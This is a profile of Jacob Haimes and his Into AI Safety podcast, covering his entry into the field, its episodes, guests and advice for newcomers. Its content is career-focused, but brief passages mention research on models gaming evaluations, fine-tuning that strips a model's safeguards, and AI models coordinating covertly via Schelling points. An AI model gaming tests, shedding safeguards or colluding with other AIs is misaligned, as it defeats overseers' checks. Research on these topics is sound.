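# Jacob Haimes and the Into AI Safety podcast

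## Who Jacob Haimes is and why he started the podcast

*Into AI Safety* is an interview podcast about artificial intelligence (AI), the harm it could do, and the people who try to prevent that harm. Jacob Haimes, an engineer by training who lives in Colorado, started it in October 2023, when he was trying to get into this line of work and mostly failing. He planned to record the advice he received so that others in the same position could use it. In March 2024 he turned the show towards a general audience, and by November 2026 it had 35 episodes.

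AI safety covers research, policy and advocacy meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, from experiments on the inner workings of models to the drafting of laws. Field-building means bringing people, money and institutions into a field, for example by running courses and fellowships. Ryan Kidd co-directs one such fellowship, MATS, which pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with established mentors. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he argues that good field-builders have a multiplier effect because each helps recruit and train many others, though he admits that he has an obvious interest in the claim. Haimes was still outside the field when he started his podcast as an attempt at field-building.

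### A newcomer near Boulder

In autumn 2023, Haimes introduced himself on LessWrong, a forum where people in AI safety discuss their work, in a post titled *Documenting Journey Into AI Safety*. He wrote that he lived just outside Boulder and had a master's degree in computational modelling. *Jacob Haimes Resume* (Haimes, 2025) dates the master's to May 2022, a year after his bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering from the same university, and lists two papers for a robotics conference. He began helping to run a healthcare organisation's information systems in May 2022, and by the time he wrote the post he had cut his job to part time.

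He had prepared for AI safety by taking an AI governance course from BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs introductory courses on AI safety and governance, and by doing the readings for its more technical course on his own. He had also asked around on Discord servers and applied for every opening he was eligible for, without success, so he began to create his own opportunities. Someone he met through the governance course introduced him to a researcher who agreed to work with him on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations happen inside a neural network. He was also many drafts into a proposal to lead a project at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams do research together. He had doubted that he was qualified until he wrote to Linda Linsefors, who had posted the call for project leads, and she told him he could be a good fit.

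### The argument for recording a career change

Haimes begins by explaining that he had to choose whether to build up his skills and apply for jobs or do a PhD first. The people he consulted mostly advised him against the PhD, and he gives three reasons. A doctorate is most useful to someone who already knows which problem to study, and he did not. The field was small and growing, so early work might shape what came later. And AI as capable as a human, or capable enough to transform society, might arrive too soon for a newcomer to spend years on a degree.

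The same people told him that courses help somewhat and that contributing to real projects helps much more. But when he looked for places to contribute, most employers wanted five or more years of relevant work, or a master's degree with a PhD preferred. A large share of the positions open to beginners required a move to Washington, the San Francisco Bay Area or London, and competition for all of them was fierce. People in the field often said that it needed more people. Haimes thought it would be more honest to say it needed "more sufficiently experienced and credentialed people", and in a footnote to *Documenting Journey Into AI Safety* he links to a March 2023 post claiming that OpenAI would gladly hire more alignment researchers if there were any great ones.

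Newcomers are told to skip the PhD, then find that employers want what a PhD would have given them. According to Haimes, a PhD provides a fairly stable salary for three to five years and practice in research under someone who knows much more. In principle, anyone with the knowledge and the time could offer that practice outside a university. But experts in a fast-growing field don't have time to guide every newcomer, keep up their own research and also have a life. Haimes thinks this shortage of experienced guides, the mentorship bottleneck, is the main thing holding newcomers back.

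Haimes reasoned that if mentors could not give more hours, more people should benefit from the hours they already gave. He planned to record his meetings with mentors and peers, with their permission, cut them down to the useful parts and publish them. He credits the idea to Peter Gebauer, with whom he had been discussing the problem. Haimes introduced the show on 23 October 2023 in *Into AI Safety Podcast* (Haimes, 2023), calling it an amplifier of the mentorship he received and a "mentorship proxy" for other people making the same move.

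Haimes had no figures for this diagnosis, only his own search and conversations, but later evidence supports it. *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI safety folk often or sometimes feel …*, a survey of AI safety professionals in Australia and New Zealand, found that the lack of local jobs and the lack of mentorship were among the top barriers. At the end of 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research, and reported that a shortage of senior people who can supervise others was a major bottleneck for technical organisations, even those with money to hire. These are impressions from interviews, and MATS supplies mentors, so it has some reason to find a shortage of them. Haimes treated the demanding job advertisements and the shortage of mentors as separate obstacles, but on Teichman's account the shortage explains the advertisements, because an organisation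 with nobody free to train a beginner will only hire people who need little training.

### Whether advice to one person helps a stranger

Haimes's plan depends most on its least supported assumption, that much of the feedback one person gets will be valuable to others. He calls this his "intuition" and offers no evidence for it. He also concedes that listening to a recording will not be as good as talking to one's own mentor.

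In a comment on Haimes's post, a first-time LessWrong commenter with a full-time job wrote that Haimes's situation sounded familiar. The reader asked where groups were working on particular problems and wanted guidance on setting sensible goals. Haimes had this kind of listener in mind for the podcast. He replied that specific recommendations would depend heavily on how much the reader knew about machine learning and how much time they had. His general advice was to join a BlueDot cohort, because its members can become collaborators, and to create opportunities rather than wait for openings, because he had got much further that way. The reader answered that even a few names and resources had been incredibly valuable.

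That exchange suggests that the names of programmes and a sense of which strategies tend to work are useful to other people. A judgement on what one particular person should do next is not, though it is a good part of what people want a mentor for. Some of Haimes's own material was probably partly useful to others. A mentor's comments on how to narrow a research proposal could help anyone writing one, but comments on whether his idea was any good would help almost nobody else.

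Haimes could spend months making his own opportunities because he had a steady part-time income. He later acknowledged in a forum comment, under the username jacobhaimes, that doing so takes a more stable financial situation than many people have.

A mentor can also vouch for a person, which a recording can't do. The hiring managers MATS Research interviewed gave more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, than to credentials, interviews or even publications. A listener could learn all the advice Haimes received and still have nobody to endorse them.

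People will only give some advice in private. When Haimes interviewed Kidd for the podcast in February 2026, Kidd said that those who work in the field's shared offices learn a great deal that nobody publishes, partly because some honest opinions would look bad in public. Recording a conversation might capture a little of this, but it might just as easily make a mentor more careful.

The plan was still reasonable because it required little extra work. The mentors were going to have those conversations anyway, and publishing them took some editing by Haimes and almost no effort from the mentors. That would be worthwhile if a small part of the advice helped a modest number of listeners. But Haimes hoped for more. He wrote that such a series could significantly increase the number of people able to enter the field, and his own diagnosis makes that doubtful. If organisations are short of people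 to supervise beginners, then better-informed beginners will make stronger applications for the same few places. The series could add to the total only if some listeners went on to do useful work without a supervisor, or started something of their own, as Haimes had begun to do.

### The conflict of interest he raised himself

While drafting the post, Haimes noticed that a suspicious reader could take it for an attempt to get the best mentors for himself under the guise of helping others. The worry was reasonable, since he was asking busy experts for time that his audience also wanted. He said he was confident he would find good mentors eventually, because he was committed to the field and had a stable job, and that he did not want to take them from anyone else. He promised to mentor others once he had the skills and experience, and asked people deciding whether to contact or mentor him not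 to count the series in his favour.

The request about the series was presumably sincere, but it is nearly impossible to honour. Anyone Haimes asked for permission to record knew about the podcast, and could hardly ignore the fact that an hour with him might reach many others. Nobody could check whether they had honoured the request, either. The show has been useful to his career, and he lists it on his résumé as professional experience, along with the experts he has interviewed. There is nothing improper in that, and he had warned readers before the first episode that it might happen. Unlike the request, his promise to mentor can be checked.

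### What he has done since

Haimes got into the field quickly. He released the introductory episode on 22 October 2023, left the healthcare organisation in January 2024 and, according to his résumé, started with three AI safety organisations that February.

The main organization is Apart Research, which describes itself as an incubator of people and research. It runs large weekend hackathons, selects promising entrants, and supports them through a development stage called the Studio and then a Fellowship. On his résumé, Haimes lists his title there as Research Project Manager from the start, but Apart's fundraising page on Manifund, a site where projects seek charitable donations, lists him as a Research Assistant. The résumé probably applies a later title to the whole period. By January 2026 he was signing as Research Programs Lead. He managed projects for teams spread across different places,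 and counts six papers accepted at academic workshops in 2024.

Haimes led the writing of grant applications at the Odyssean Institute, a think tank that combines computer modelling, expert judgement and public deliberation to improve policy on catastrophic risks. The grants were meant to fund applying this method to advanced machine learning. He also drew up a list of more than 90 open questions about how people develop, use and govern AI. The institute began its first full run of the method, on AI, in February 2026 with foresight exercises by experts on AI risk. The main phase, a citizens' assembly in the United Kingdom, followed and was due to finish in November.

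For his third post, he returned to BlueDot to lead weekly discussions for cohorts like the one he had been in the year before. He has done all this without relocating, though many of the jobs for beginners required it. In the interview with Kidd, Haimes said that he still lived in Colorado and that the organisations he worked for were fully remote, though he granted that being where everybody else is has some value.

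Alongside these jobs, he founded Kairos.fm, the podcast network that publishes *Into AI Safety* and *muckrAIkers*, a show about AI hype. According to his résumé, the two shows had released a combined 54 episodes by February 2025. Haimes has written that one of his core goals for the network was to help other people start their own projects, such as podcasts. The network has helped start at least one, a show about universal basic income hosted by Joe Williams, which Haimes introduced on *Into AI Safety* on 1 June 2026.

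Haimes appears to have kept his promise to mentor. Within four months of the first episode he was guiding newcomers at BlueDot, and by February 2025 he had, by his own count, worked closely with more than 45 people. Leading a discussion group is less demanding than supervising someone's research, however.

His work at Apart comes closer to what he had been missing in 2023. He has described a participant named Callum who came out of the Studio with a proposal on Schelling coordination, in which parties who cannot communicate settle on the same choice because it stands out to all of them. The concern is that AI models might coordinate this way. Haimes and his colleagues doubted that the full set of investigations was worth doing, but Callum was dedicated and communicated well, so they accepted a smaller version, a systematic review of the existing literature. There turned out to be too little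 literature for such a review to mean much, and Haimes considers this an oversight by the Apart team.

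## The show's formats, its change of direction and its guests

Haimes planned *Into AI Safety* as an audio journal. After an opening episode about his path so far, he would follow his AI Safety Camp proposal and his interpretability research, adding new projects as they came along. He was already meeting people he knew from his courses several times a week, and he planned to use recordings of those meetings. He later called these episodes research ride-alongs. Some were feedback sessions on a document and others were team meetings. He mixed them with interviews and short solo episodes he called minisodes.

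### Feedback on a proposal and on a failed application

The first feedback episode, from November 2023, is a 57-minute conversation with Remmelt Ellen, who helps run AI Safety Camp. In *The Effect of Machine Learning on Bio-Engineered Pandemic Risk*, Haimes proposed to estimate how much AI raises the chance of a catastrophic pandemic from an engineered pathogen. He would start from a world without advanced machine learning and use historical data to see how the number of attacks with a weapon depends on how easily people can get one. Then he would estimate how much particular AI capabilities lower the barriers to getting one. He hoped the result would persuade lawmakers to restrict the most dangerous capabilities.

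He published the draft as it stood on the day of the recording, including its weak points. He had planned to compare access to guns with shootings in different countries, and noticed only while writing that this might turn AI safety into a partisan issue. He wrote that he was not sure what to do about it. Listeners can read the draft and then hear one of the camp's organisers respond to it. The conversation also went well beyond the draft, and Into AI Safety's *FEEDBACK* page for the episode links to nine sources that came up, including three on how further training can remove a language model's safeguards.

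In February 2024 Haimes released a second session, in which Esben Kran of Apart Research reviews his application for a career-transition grant from Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. They spend about seven minutes on the budget, eleven on the application questions and a minute and a half on the CV. Haimes applied soon afterwards and did not get the grant. According to Into AI Safety's *FEEDBACK* page for this episode, he still thought the recording could help other applicants and help him the next time he applied.

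Guides to grant applications usually use successful applications as examples, so a reader can easily conclude that anyone who fails must have made a mistake. In this episode, a careful applicant gets advice from someone who knows the field, and the listener knows from the start that the application was still refused. Haimes found work in the field anyway, joining Apart, Kran's organisation, in the month the episode came out.

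Haimes recorded the episode before he applied, so listeners can't learn from it why Open Philanthropy turned him down. The application he published also predates Kran's comments, so it may differ from the one he sent. Listeners can't tell whether Kran's advice improved the application or missed the real problem. The episode is more useful as a warning that good applications can fail than as a model to copy.

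### The hackathon, the minisodes and the first interviews

In November 2023 Haimes and a team entered a hackathon run by Apart on evaluations, which are tests of what AI models can do and how they behave. He made two episodes from the team's meetings, 69 and 49 minutes long. In the second, recorded after some early experiments, the team members pitch ideas to one another, including extending earlier work on "locked models" and building "retroactive holdout datasets", new sets of questions that match an old public test. They then go through preliminary results and decide what to do next. The holdout idea became their entry, *Detecting Implicit Gaming through Retrospective Evaluation Sets*, which won first place, according to *Hackathon and Staying Up-to-Date in AI*. A research paper later grew out of it.

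The minisodes mostly run for 10 to 20 minutes, and each covers one practical topic. In December 2023, Haimes made one on how to apply to research and mentorship programmes, with links to MATS, AI Safety Camp, BlueDot and others. The one on portfolios covers what to include, how much visual design matters, how to write the "About" page and which tools to use. In a nine-minute minisode on reading research papers, he explains how a typical paper is structured and in what order to read it. This was preparation for episodes in which he would summarise papers himself, but he made only one before the show changed direction, a half-hour summary of a survey of large language models. He was giving advice within two months of his first episode, when he had little more experience than his listeners. He seems to have known this, since he warned in the minisode on following AI news that he was constantly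 revising his methods.

Haimes first interviewed peers. Alice Rigg, an interpretability researcher from Ottawa, talked for 71 minutes about their own path and about applying to programmes. Darryl Wright, who had worked on classifying supernovae, discussed a project he and Haimes were still working on. They wanted to know what happens if training penalises a neural network for polysemanticity, where a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. Wright described their small test model, the task they gave it and the obstacles they met. He was probably the unnamed interpretability collaborator Haimes had mentioned when announcing the podcast.

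Haimes had released 15 episodes by early March 2024, of which eight were minisodes, four were ride-alongs and three were interviews. The ride-alongs were long and make up about three hours and 40 minutes of the nearly eight and a half hours released. But only the sessions with Ellen and Kran record an experienced person advising him on his own work, which was the material he had founded the show for.

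### The restructure of March 2024

Haimes had already reorganised the podcast once, in December 2023, after a month's break. On 11 March 2024 he announced a bigger change in a 13-minute minisode, "Restructure Vol. 2". The main feed would now carry content about AI for a general audience. He would keep making research ride-alongs but release them on Patreon, where people pay to support creators. He also said in the recording that he would take some older episodes off the feed, but he then changed his mind and added a note to the description saying that everything already published would stay.

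In that description, Haimes attributes the change to some advice he had received and further thought about his personal goals. He had also started at Apart and the Odyssean Institute the month before, so he was no longer an outsider documenting his attempts to get in. As an employee, he may not have been able to publish work meetings as freely as a volunteer can publish a hackathon, though he does not mention this.

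The change made sense for a general audience, since few people outside the field want to listen to a 69-minute team meeting. But it was worse for his original listeners, because the ride-alongs were the closest thing the show had to mentorship, and newcomers without contacts now had to find them on a separate site.

In October 2023, Haimes wanted the show to be a "mentorship proxy" for people changing careers. By December, he no longer promised a substitute for a mentor and was calling the show a resource for people who want to get involved but have difficulty taking the next steps. By May 2024, he described its aim as making it easier for "everyone, regardless of background" to take part in conversations about the rules that should govern AI. That wording was still on Into AI Safety's front page in November 2026.

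The new aim does not assume that listeners want a job in AI safety. However, its wording describes the audience better than the content, since several later episodes have little to do with rules, such as one on what sentience means and one on how to train safer models.

### Guests since March 2024

The first guest of the new period was Peter Park, a postdoctoral researcher with Max Tegmark at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Haimes released the first part of their interview a week before he announced the restructure. Park had co-founded StakeOut.AI, a non-profit meant to make AI go well for humans. His co-founders were Harry Luk and a woman whose name Haimes had to remove because of her new position. In the first part they discuss the group's governance scorecard, a Hollywood webinar, comments to the US government on regulation, and the European Union's AI Act. The second part comes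 with links to petitions.

When the first part came out, Haimes told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that funding pressures had recently forced StakeOut.AI to dissolve. The three parts last three hours and 42 minutes, which is long for a small organisation that no longer existed. But they gave listeners a detailed account of advocacy work from someone whose group had just run short of money, which they would be unlikely to get from a successful organisation.

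Twenty guests have appeared since that March. The dates and roles below come from the show's episode descriptions and from Into AI Safety's *All Episodes*.

| Date | Guest | Role |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 (three parts) | Peter Park | Co-founder of StakeOut.AI |
| June 2024 | Igor Krawczuk | Researcher, then finishing his doctorate |
| May 2025 | Tristan Williams and Felix de Simone | Studied contact between citizens and lawmakers at AI Safety Camp |
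| June 2025 | Will Petillo | Onboarding team lead at PauseAI |
| August 2025 | Andres Sepulveda Morales | Founder of Red Mage Creative; leads a local AI group in Fort Collins, Colorado |
| September 2025 | Li-Lian Ang | First hire and product manager at BlueDot Impact |
| October 2025 | Alistair Lowe-Norris | Chief Responsible AI Officer at Iridius |
| November 2025 | David Thorstad | Philosopher |
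| December 2025 | Sean McGregor | Founder of the AI Incident Database; works on AI auditing at AVERI |
| February 2026 | Ryan Kidd | Co-leads MATS |
| March 2026 | Jacy Reese-Anthis | Founder of Sentience Institute |
| April 2026 | Su Cizem | Analyst at the Future Society |
| May 2026 | Zainab Majid | Co-founder of Asymmetric Security |
| June 2026 | Joe Williams | Host of a podcast on universal basic income |
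| June–November 2026 | Ethan Roland | Alignment researcher |
| June–November 2026 | Evan Miyazono | Founder of Atlas Computing |
| June–November 2026 | Etienne Brisson and Allan Brooks | Founder and programme director of the Human Line Project |
| Autumn 2026 | Alex Obadia | Guest on how AI agents could negotiate and coordinate |

In early 2024 Haimes released an episode every Monday for 13 weeks. He then published only the Krawczuk interview, in early June, before the feed resumed on 19 May 2025. He was making his other podcast, *muckrAIkers*, during that gap, which probably explains part of it. Since May 2025 he has released an interview roughly every five weeks, usually 70 to 105 minutes long.

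Ang and Kidd are field-builders, and Sepulveda Morales is one on a local scale. The advocates include Park and Petillo, whose organisation campaigns to pause the development of the most advanced models. Tristan Williams and de Simone are partly advocates and partly policy analysts, since they studied whether contacting a representative about AI is useful and concluded that it is. Cizem works on international agreement on thresholds that AI must never cross. Lowe-Norris works on compliance standards and what buyers can demand of AI companies.

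Fewer of the guests are technical researchers than the show's name might suggest. Roland works on making models safer by shaping what they learn, so that safety does not depend on guardrails added afterwards. McGregor studies why tests of AI systems go wrong, and Majid had spent years responding to cyber attacks. Krawczuk and Thorstad appeared mainly to criticise the field's politics and one of its central arguments. Most recently, Haimes has invited people AI has directly affected, or others who speak for them. Joe Williams lost his livelihood as a freelance translator to AI in 2025, and Brisson and Brooks discussed psychological harm from AI.

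The first guests, Rigg and Wright, could fairly be called "early-career researchers", but few of the later ones could. At most five of the 20 fit the description. Park had finished his doctorate in 2023, Krawczuk and Reese-Anthis were completing theirs, and Tristan Williams and de Simone had done their study at a programme that takes newcomers. Reese-Anthis, however, had already founded an institute. At least seven of the 20 have founded or co-founded an organisation, and Haimes, commenting on a forum as jacobhaimes, invited any founder who was reading to come on the show. Newcomers therefore hear from much more experienced people than they did at the start, but usually after those people have succeeded. The Kran and Park episodes are more useful to someone who expects to be turned down.

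Many guests come from Haimes's circle. Krawczuk is his co-host on *muckrAIkers*, and Joe Williams has a show on his network. Haimes introduces Ang as "my good friend", whom he met through a BlueDot course, and the Majid interview has a chapter on their shared history. Haimes found Park's story through AI Safety Camp, which he credits with making that interview possible. The pattern is stronger in the earlier sessions, since Wright was a collaborator and Kran's organisation soon hired Haimes.

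A new host without a big audience has to start with people who will answer his messages. Friends may speak more freely than strangers, but they are also harder to press. In the notes to the Ang episode, Haimes says that BlueDot is hiring, recommends applying, and asks applicants to mention the podcast. He discloses that he has worked for BlueDot as a course facilitator, so listeners can discount the recommendation. Thorstad, Kidd and McGregor have no such obvious tie to him, and he says he pushed Kidd on some hard questions, including how independent MATS can be of its funders.

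### Production and funding

In a January 2024 minisode about starting a podcast, Haimes links to the recording tools OBS, Craig and Riverside. Chase Precopia wrote the show's music and, according to Haimes, took over the editing and mastering from episode 3. The show's *Creators and Guests* lists him as editor on 16 episodes.

Haimes also adds asides, in which he breaks into a conversation to explain or check something. In the first Park episode, he explains foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies build products on. He later told a listener that he had struggled to find solid figures for what such models cost to train, because the companies' own rough numbers included salaries. The Joe Williams interview has two asides, one on Sam Altman's basic-income research and his cryptocurrency project, Worldcoin. A short sound plays when there is a link to go with what listeners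 are hearing.

The notes for the Krawczuk interview, which lasts almost three hours, have 115 additional links, and Haimes picks out a few as particularly worthwhile. Since March 2026 he has put only the "critical links" in podcast apps and kept the full lists on the Kairos.fm website. Metacast, a podcast app, has transcripts of the episodes.

The interviews are free, but Haimes asks listeners to help pay for them. He began with memberships and a Patreon page for the show, and now uses a Patreon page for the whole Kairos.fm network. Subscribers get extended versions of some episodes, including those with Ang, Lowe-Norris and Reese-Anthis. For the Majid interview, Haimes offers more than 30 extra minutes for $2 a month, and says that subscriptions make the podcast "a bit more sustainable". Even 100 subscribers at that price would bring in only $200 a month before fees, so the show probably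 still depends mostly on his unpaid time.

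## What the show tells newcomers, and how it compares with courses and other podcasts

Haimes stopped making minisodes in March 2024, so newcomers now have to get career advice from his interviews. The fullest source is his conversation with Ryan Kidd, released in February 2026. In an hour and a half, they discuss what kinds of people AI safety organisations lack, how MATS chooses its mentors and where a newcomer should live.

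### Kidd's case for amplifiers

Haimes begins by asking what the easiest gains in field-building are. Kidd's answer is to find amplifiers, meaning people managers with enough technical knowledge to make other researchers more productive. The nearest job in the technology industry is the technical program manager, who may write little code but must understand what the engineers are doing. Kidd says many amplifiers, himself included, are researchers who burned out and found they preferred working with people. Most research managers at MATS have some academic experience, and others have come from consulting or start-ups.

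His evidence is 31 interviews that MATS conducted in early 2024. On the show he describes the interviewees as leaders or hiring managers at the major AI safety labs. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, by yams, Jones and colleagues including Kidd, describes a more mixed group that included funders, social scientists and policy experts. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted amplifiers most. Smaller ones usually had little money and founders who could manage people themselves, so they preferred iterators, who make progress by running many experiments within an established line of research. The safety teams at the largest AI companies also put iterators first. Kidd's claim is therefore strongest for medium-sized organisations, and it relies on the few interviews about them, which were two years old when the episode came out.

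Drawing on those interviews, yams and colleagues also write that the general job market has plenty of amplifiers, and that organisations often hire them with little experience of AI safety. They suggest that the field may not need to train its own, although too few were arriving from outside. On the show, Kidd regrets that no good training process for amplifiers exists. An experienced manager from another industry seems to have an opening, but a newcomer who has never managed anyone will be competing with people who have done it for years.

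Haimes, who also considers himself an amplifier, suspects that people with technical training avoid these jobs because the field looks down on operations work. He and Li-Lian Ang of BlueDot had both seen people look disappointed when they heard the word "operations". Kidd agrees that the field looks down on operations, but he thinks operations and amplifier roles are different jobs, and MATS has plenty of applicants for operations, of whom it recently hired only 2 to 3%.

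Haimes also worries the field is training too many iterators. A friend had compared this to training paralegals when there is a shortage of lawyers. Kidd replies that a good iterator forms and tests original hypotheses, as he did when he was a physicist, and that the people running labs tell him they already have more ideas than they can carry out. Haimes then says he has met one or two MATS alumni at Apart who had strong technical skills but were weaker at forming a hypothesis, testing it rigorously and analysing the results.

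Kidd grants that some mentors teach this better than others, and says choosing the right people matters more to MATS's results than training them. He thinks research judgement comes mainly from repetition. Haimes agrees and says this is why the PhD exists.

### How MATS picks its mentors

At first, Kidd mostly chose MATS mentors from researchers whose writing had influenced him or who worked around the same office. As the programme grew from 30 participants to 60, he decided this was too arbitrary a way to steer a young field. MATS now asks a committee of experts to judge the applicants. For the summer 2026 programme, 275 people applied to be mentors, 30 advisers reviewed them, and MATS rejected about 80%. It accepted the top tenth outright and dropped the bottom 40%. It decided on the rest by looking at how fellows and staff had rated returning mentors and which neglected research areas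 new mentors would cover. The mentors then choose the fellows, with some input from MATS.

Kidd thinks MATS survived partly because he studied how its main funder, Coefficient Giving, made decisions and built the committee from the experts it would consult. Haimes calls this a red flag, or perhaps an orange one, because it sounds as though MATS picks mentors to please its funders. Kidd says it doesn't. In the early days, grant managers discussed with him which research they wanted to support, but MATS has made its choices without consulting Coefficient Giving for at least two and a half years, and he finds other funders more particular.

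Kidd's reply shows only that Coefficient Giving doesn't approve individual mentors, and Haimes's question was broader. A funder has little reason to interfere with a committee designed to reproduce its judgement. The places Kidd reserves for unusual research give some protection against everyone backing the same ideas, but MATS also decides which unusual ideas deserve them. If MATS and Coefficient Giving both reject a newcomer, the decisions may reflect the taste of the same few people, so they are weaker evidence than two independent rejections would be.

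### Whether to move to the Bay Area

Kidd advises anyone in the United States who wants a technical safety job to move to the San Francisco Bay Area, as an actor would move to Los Angeles. He calls it a "no-brainer", though he admits that not everyone can afford it. Haimes, who can't or doesn't want to leave Colorado, asks whether people like him are out of luck.

Kidd suggests spending about three months at a programme such as MATS in Berkeley or Pivotal in London, then going home with the contacts and perhaps starting a local group. For people who can't leave home, he recommends BlueDot's courses and SPAR, a remote programme in which mentors supervise research projects. He doesn't think these can match being there in person. If he met all 300 people at a SPAR careers fair, he says, he would make 300 connections, but if those 300 came to the Bay Area, each could meet a thousand others.

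Haimes later raises a better objection, which is that field-builders try to reach as many people as possible, persuade them that AI is a problem they should work on, and then support only the strongest. He feels that he is one of the people this leaves stranded. Kidd says that MATS has always allowed remote participants and will pay for flights so that they can attend for a week. But it deliberately selects people who can lead research soonest, even if others would improve more, because research leads can go on to supervise newcomers elsewhere. Many MATS fellows have mentored at SPAR or AI Safety Camp. MATS also passes on the names of good mentors it had no room for.

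That helps people outside the main cities only if the other programmes grow as fast as the number of people recruited, and Kidd gives no figures for this. He also says that in the summer of 2022, when money was plentiful, "everyone" moved to the Bay Area and very few got jobs, so it would be safer for a newcomer to win a place on a short programme before considering a move. Haimes built his career from Colorado, but mostly by managing programmes and projects for remote organisations, so his example doesn't refute advice about technical jobs.

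At the end, Haimes asks for Kidd's honest advice for someone who wants to work in AI safety and doesn't know how. Kidd says to stop planning around the possibility that human-level AI arrives in 2027. He cites a median estimate of 2033 on the forecasting site Metaculus and says that leaves time for a PhD. When he adds that it arrives later than that in half of all futures, Haimes corrects him, saying he means half of all Metaculus predictors. In 2023 Haimes had decided against a PhD partly because such AI might come too soon. Kidd is right that people who can't contribute by 2027 should prepare for a later date, but whether they should spend five years preparing depends heavily on the forecast.

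### Li-Lian Ang on BlueDot

BlueDot began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge and became known for general introductory courses. In September 2025, its first employee explained a change of approach in the Into AI Safety episode *Growing BlueDot's Impact w/ Li-Lian Ang*. BlueDot had adopted "defense-in-depth", which means building several imperfect layers of protection so that no single failure leads to disaster. It concentrated on three threats: weaker oversight in dangerous situations such as accelerated warfare, catastrophic terrorism such as a bioweapon attack, and the concentration of wealth and power, for instance in a surveillance state.

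This is probably more useful to a newcomer than a general survey of the field. A biologist or a civil servant can see where they might fit into work on bioweapons or surveillance, whereas a general course leaves them to work that out. By April 2026, when Ang discussed the framework again on the Future of Life Institute's *Defense in Depth*, the list of threats had grown to include cyber attacks and people losing their jobs and influence to AI.

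Haimes and Ang also discuss how BlueDot tries to reduce exclusion, elitism and echo chambers, which Haimes treats as common problems in AI safety. His further reading includes an essay on being welcoming and a post about belonging by David Thorstad, a critic of the field who came on the show two months later. BlueDot's courses are free and online, which helps more with exclusion than with echo chambers, because BlueDot chooses the readings and some of its discussion leaders took its courses, as Haimes did.

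The episode has a chapter on the need for advocates as well as researchers, and Haimes links to a BlueDot post arguing that AI safety needs more public advocates. Kidd unintentionally gave a good argument for this when asked what was overhyped. He named security and governance, saying that governance proposals only matter if the US administration cares enough to adopt them. If he is right, the field needs people who can make an administration care, and public pressure is one of the few ways to do that.

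### Routes outside research

Several other guests describe ways to contribute that don't begin with a competitive application. Will Petillo told Haimes that he was volunteering almost full time for PauseAI, welcoming new members. PauseAI invites each volunteer to a one-to-one call, where someone asks them to act with a local group, start one or join one of the organisation's teams. The work is unpaid, but newcomers talk to an experienced person at the start, whereas researchers usually get that chance only after winning a place somewhere.

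Writing to a legislator takes even less commitment. It requires no technical knowledge, and a listener could do it the same day. Tristan Williams and Felix de Simone, who think it is worthwhile, discussed it with Haimes for an hour and a half.

In the Into AI Safety episode *Layoffs to Leadership w/ Andres Sepulveda Morales*, Sepulveda Morales describes losing three technology jobs before he founded his own company and led the Fort Collins chapter of the Rocky Mountain AI Interest Group. Haimes encourages listeners in Colorado to attend the group's events in Fort Collins or Boulder. Kidd hopes people will start local groups like this when they go home, and Sepulveda Morales was already running one far from the main hubs.

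Su Cizem studied philosophy and describes three changes of direction on the way to her present job in policy. According to Into AI Safety's *Su Cizem*, she has worked at CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, at the think tank IAPS and at the Future Society. Her account of her career takes almost 20 minutes of the episode, and a chapter on breaking into the field takes another four. Her story is evidence that a person can enter AI policy without a technical degree, but one person's history can't show how many others tried and failed.

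### What courses and fellowships add

A listener can learn from Kidd how a fellowship chooses people, but has to join a programme to get comments on their own work.

| | Feedback | Contacts | Help with getting a job | Cost and commitment | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Into AI Safety* | None on the listener's work | Names to look up | Advice only | Free; about 90 minutes an episode | Open to anyone |
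| BlueDot | Discussion with a facilitator and a group | Other participants | A completed course; grants for some | Free and online | 47% for governance and 28% for alignment in March 2025 |
| SPAR | A mentor supervises a project | The mentor and other participants | Research experience | Remote; less commitment than MATS | By application |
| MATS | A mentor supervises research | Mentors, fellows and people in the local offices | References for those who do well | About three months, usually in Berkeley, London or Washington | About 7% |

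The show is the easiest of these to use but gives the least individual help. It is probably most useful to newcomers who are still deciding which programme to apply to.

In addition to its courses, BlueDot Impact now offers $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs and enter the field. Haimes applied to Open Philanthropy for similar support in 2024 and was turned down. A listener in his position today could also ask BlueDot.

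### Whether mentors are still scarce

In 2023 Haimes argued that newcomers were stuck because experts had no time to guide them. Kidd still calls mentorship the main bottleneck, but many experienced people are evidently willing to find the time. He says that MATS had room for only about 55 of the 275 people who offered to mentor in summer 2026, and that at least 100 good enough candidates have missed out in recent years.

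There are still too few supervisors for everyone who wants one. BlueDot Impact says more than 10,000 people have taken its courses. Its figures are 400 for 2022, 900 for 2023 and 3,500 for 2024, which implies that more than half of the total came after 2024. If each of the 275 applicants had taken on three people, they would have supervised 825. The gap is large, even though not everyone who takes an introductory course wants to do research.

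More mentors would not be enough, because jobs are scarce too. A commenter on *A plea to the laid off from an ex-Googler* reported that their organisation had received a great many qualified applicants and had rejected people who were both exceptionally talented and exceptionally persistent. This is only one hiring round, but it is consistent with MATS's low acceptance rate for operations applicants. Haimes correctly identified an early obstacle but said too little about what happens to people who get past it.

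### Other podcasts

Several other podcasts are available to newcomers, most of which require different background knowledge. AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, is for people who want to follow technical work in detail. Its host, Daniel Filan, ran mentor selection at MATS for about a year and a half. In AXRP's *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024), Filan starts with two papers from Ladish's organisation, one on how cheaply further training can remove a model's safeguards. He publishes full transcripts, which help when an argument is too dense to follow by ear. Haimes spends more time than Filan on guests' career paths and their criticisms of the field.

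The Cognitive Revolution suits people who follow the AI industry. In its episode *OpenAI's Safety Team Exodus*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz analyses the departures of senior safety staff. A newcomer would learn a lot about OpenAI from it but little about finding a job.

The 80,000 Hours Podcast is closer to Haimes's purpose, since the organisation behind it gives career advice. Kidd complained to Haimes that it interviews only researchers, then admitted that he might be overgeneralising. He was overgeneralising, since the producers say in 80,000 Hours' *AGI disagreements and misconceptions* that they invite guests from many careers, including activists. Haimes agreed with Kidd and explained that, in his experience, a researcher's latest paper gives an episode a ready-made theme, whereas with a guest like Kidd the host has to plan the whole conversation.

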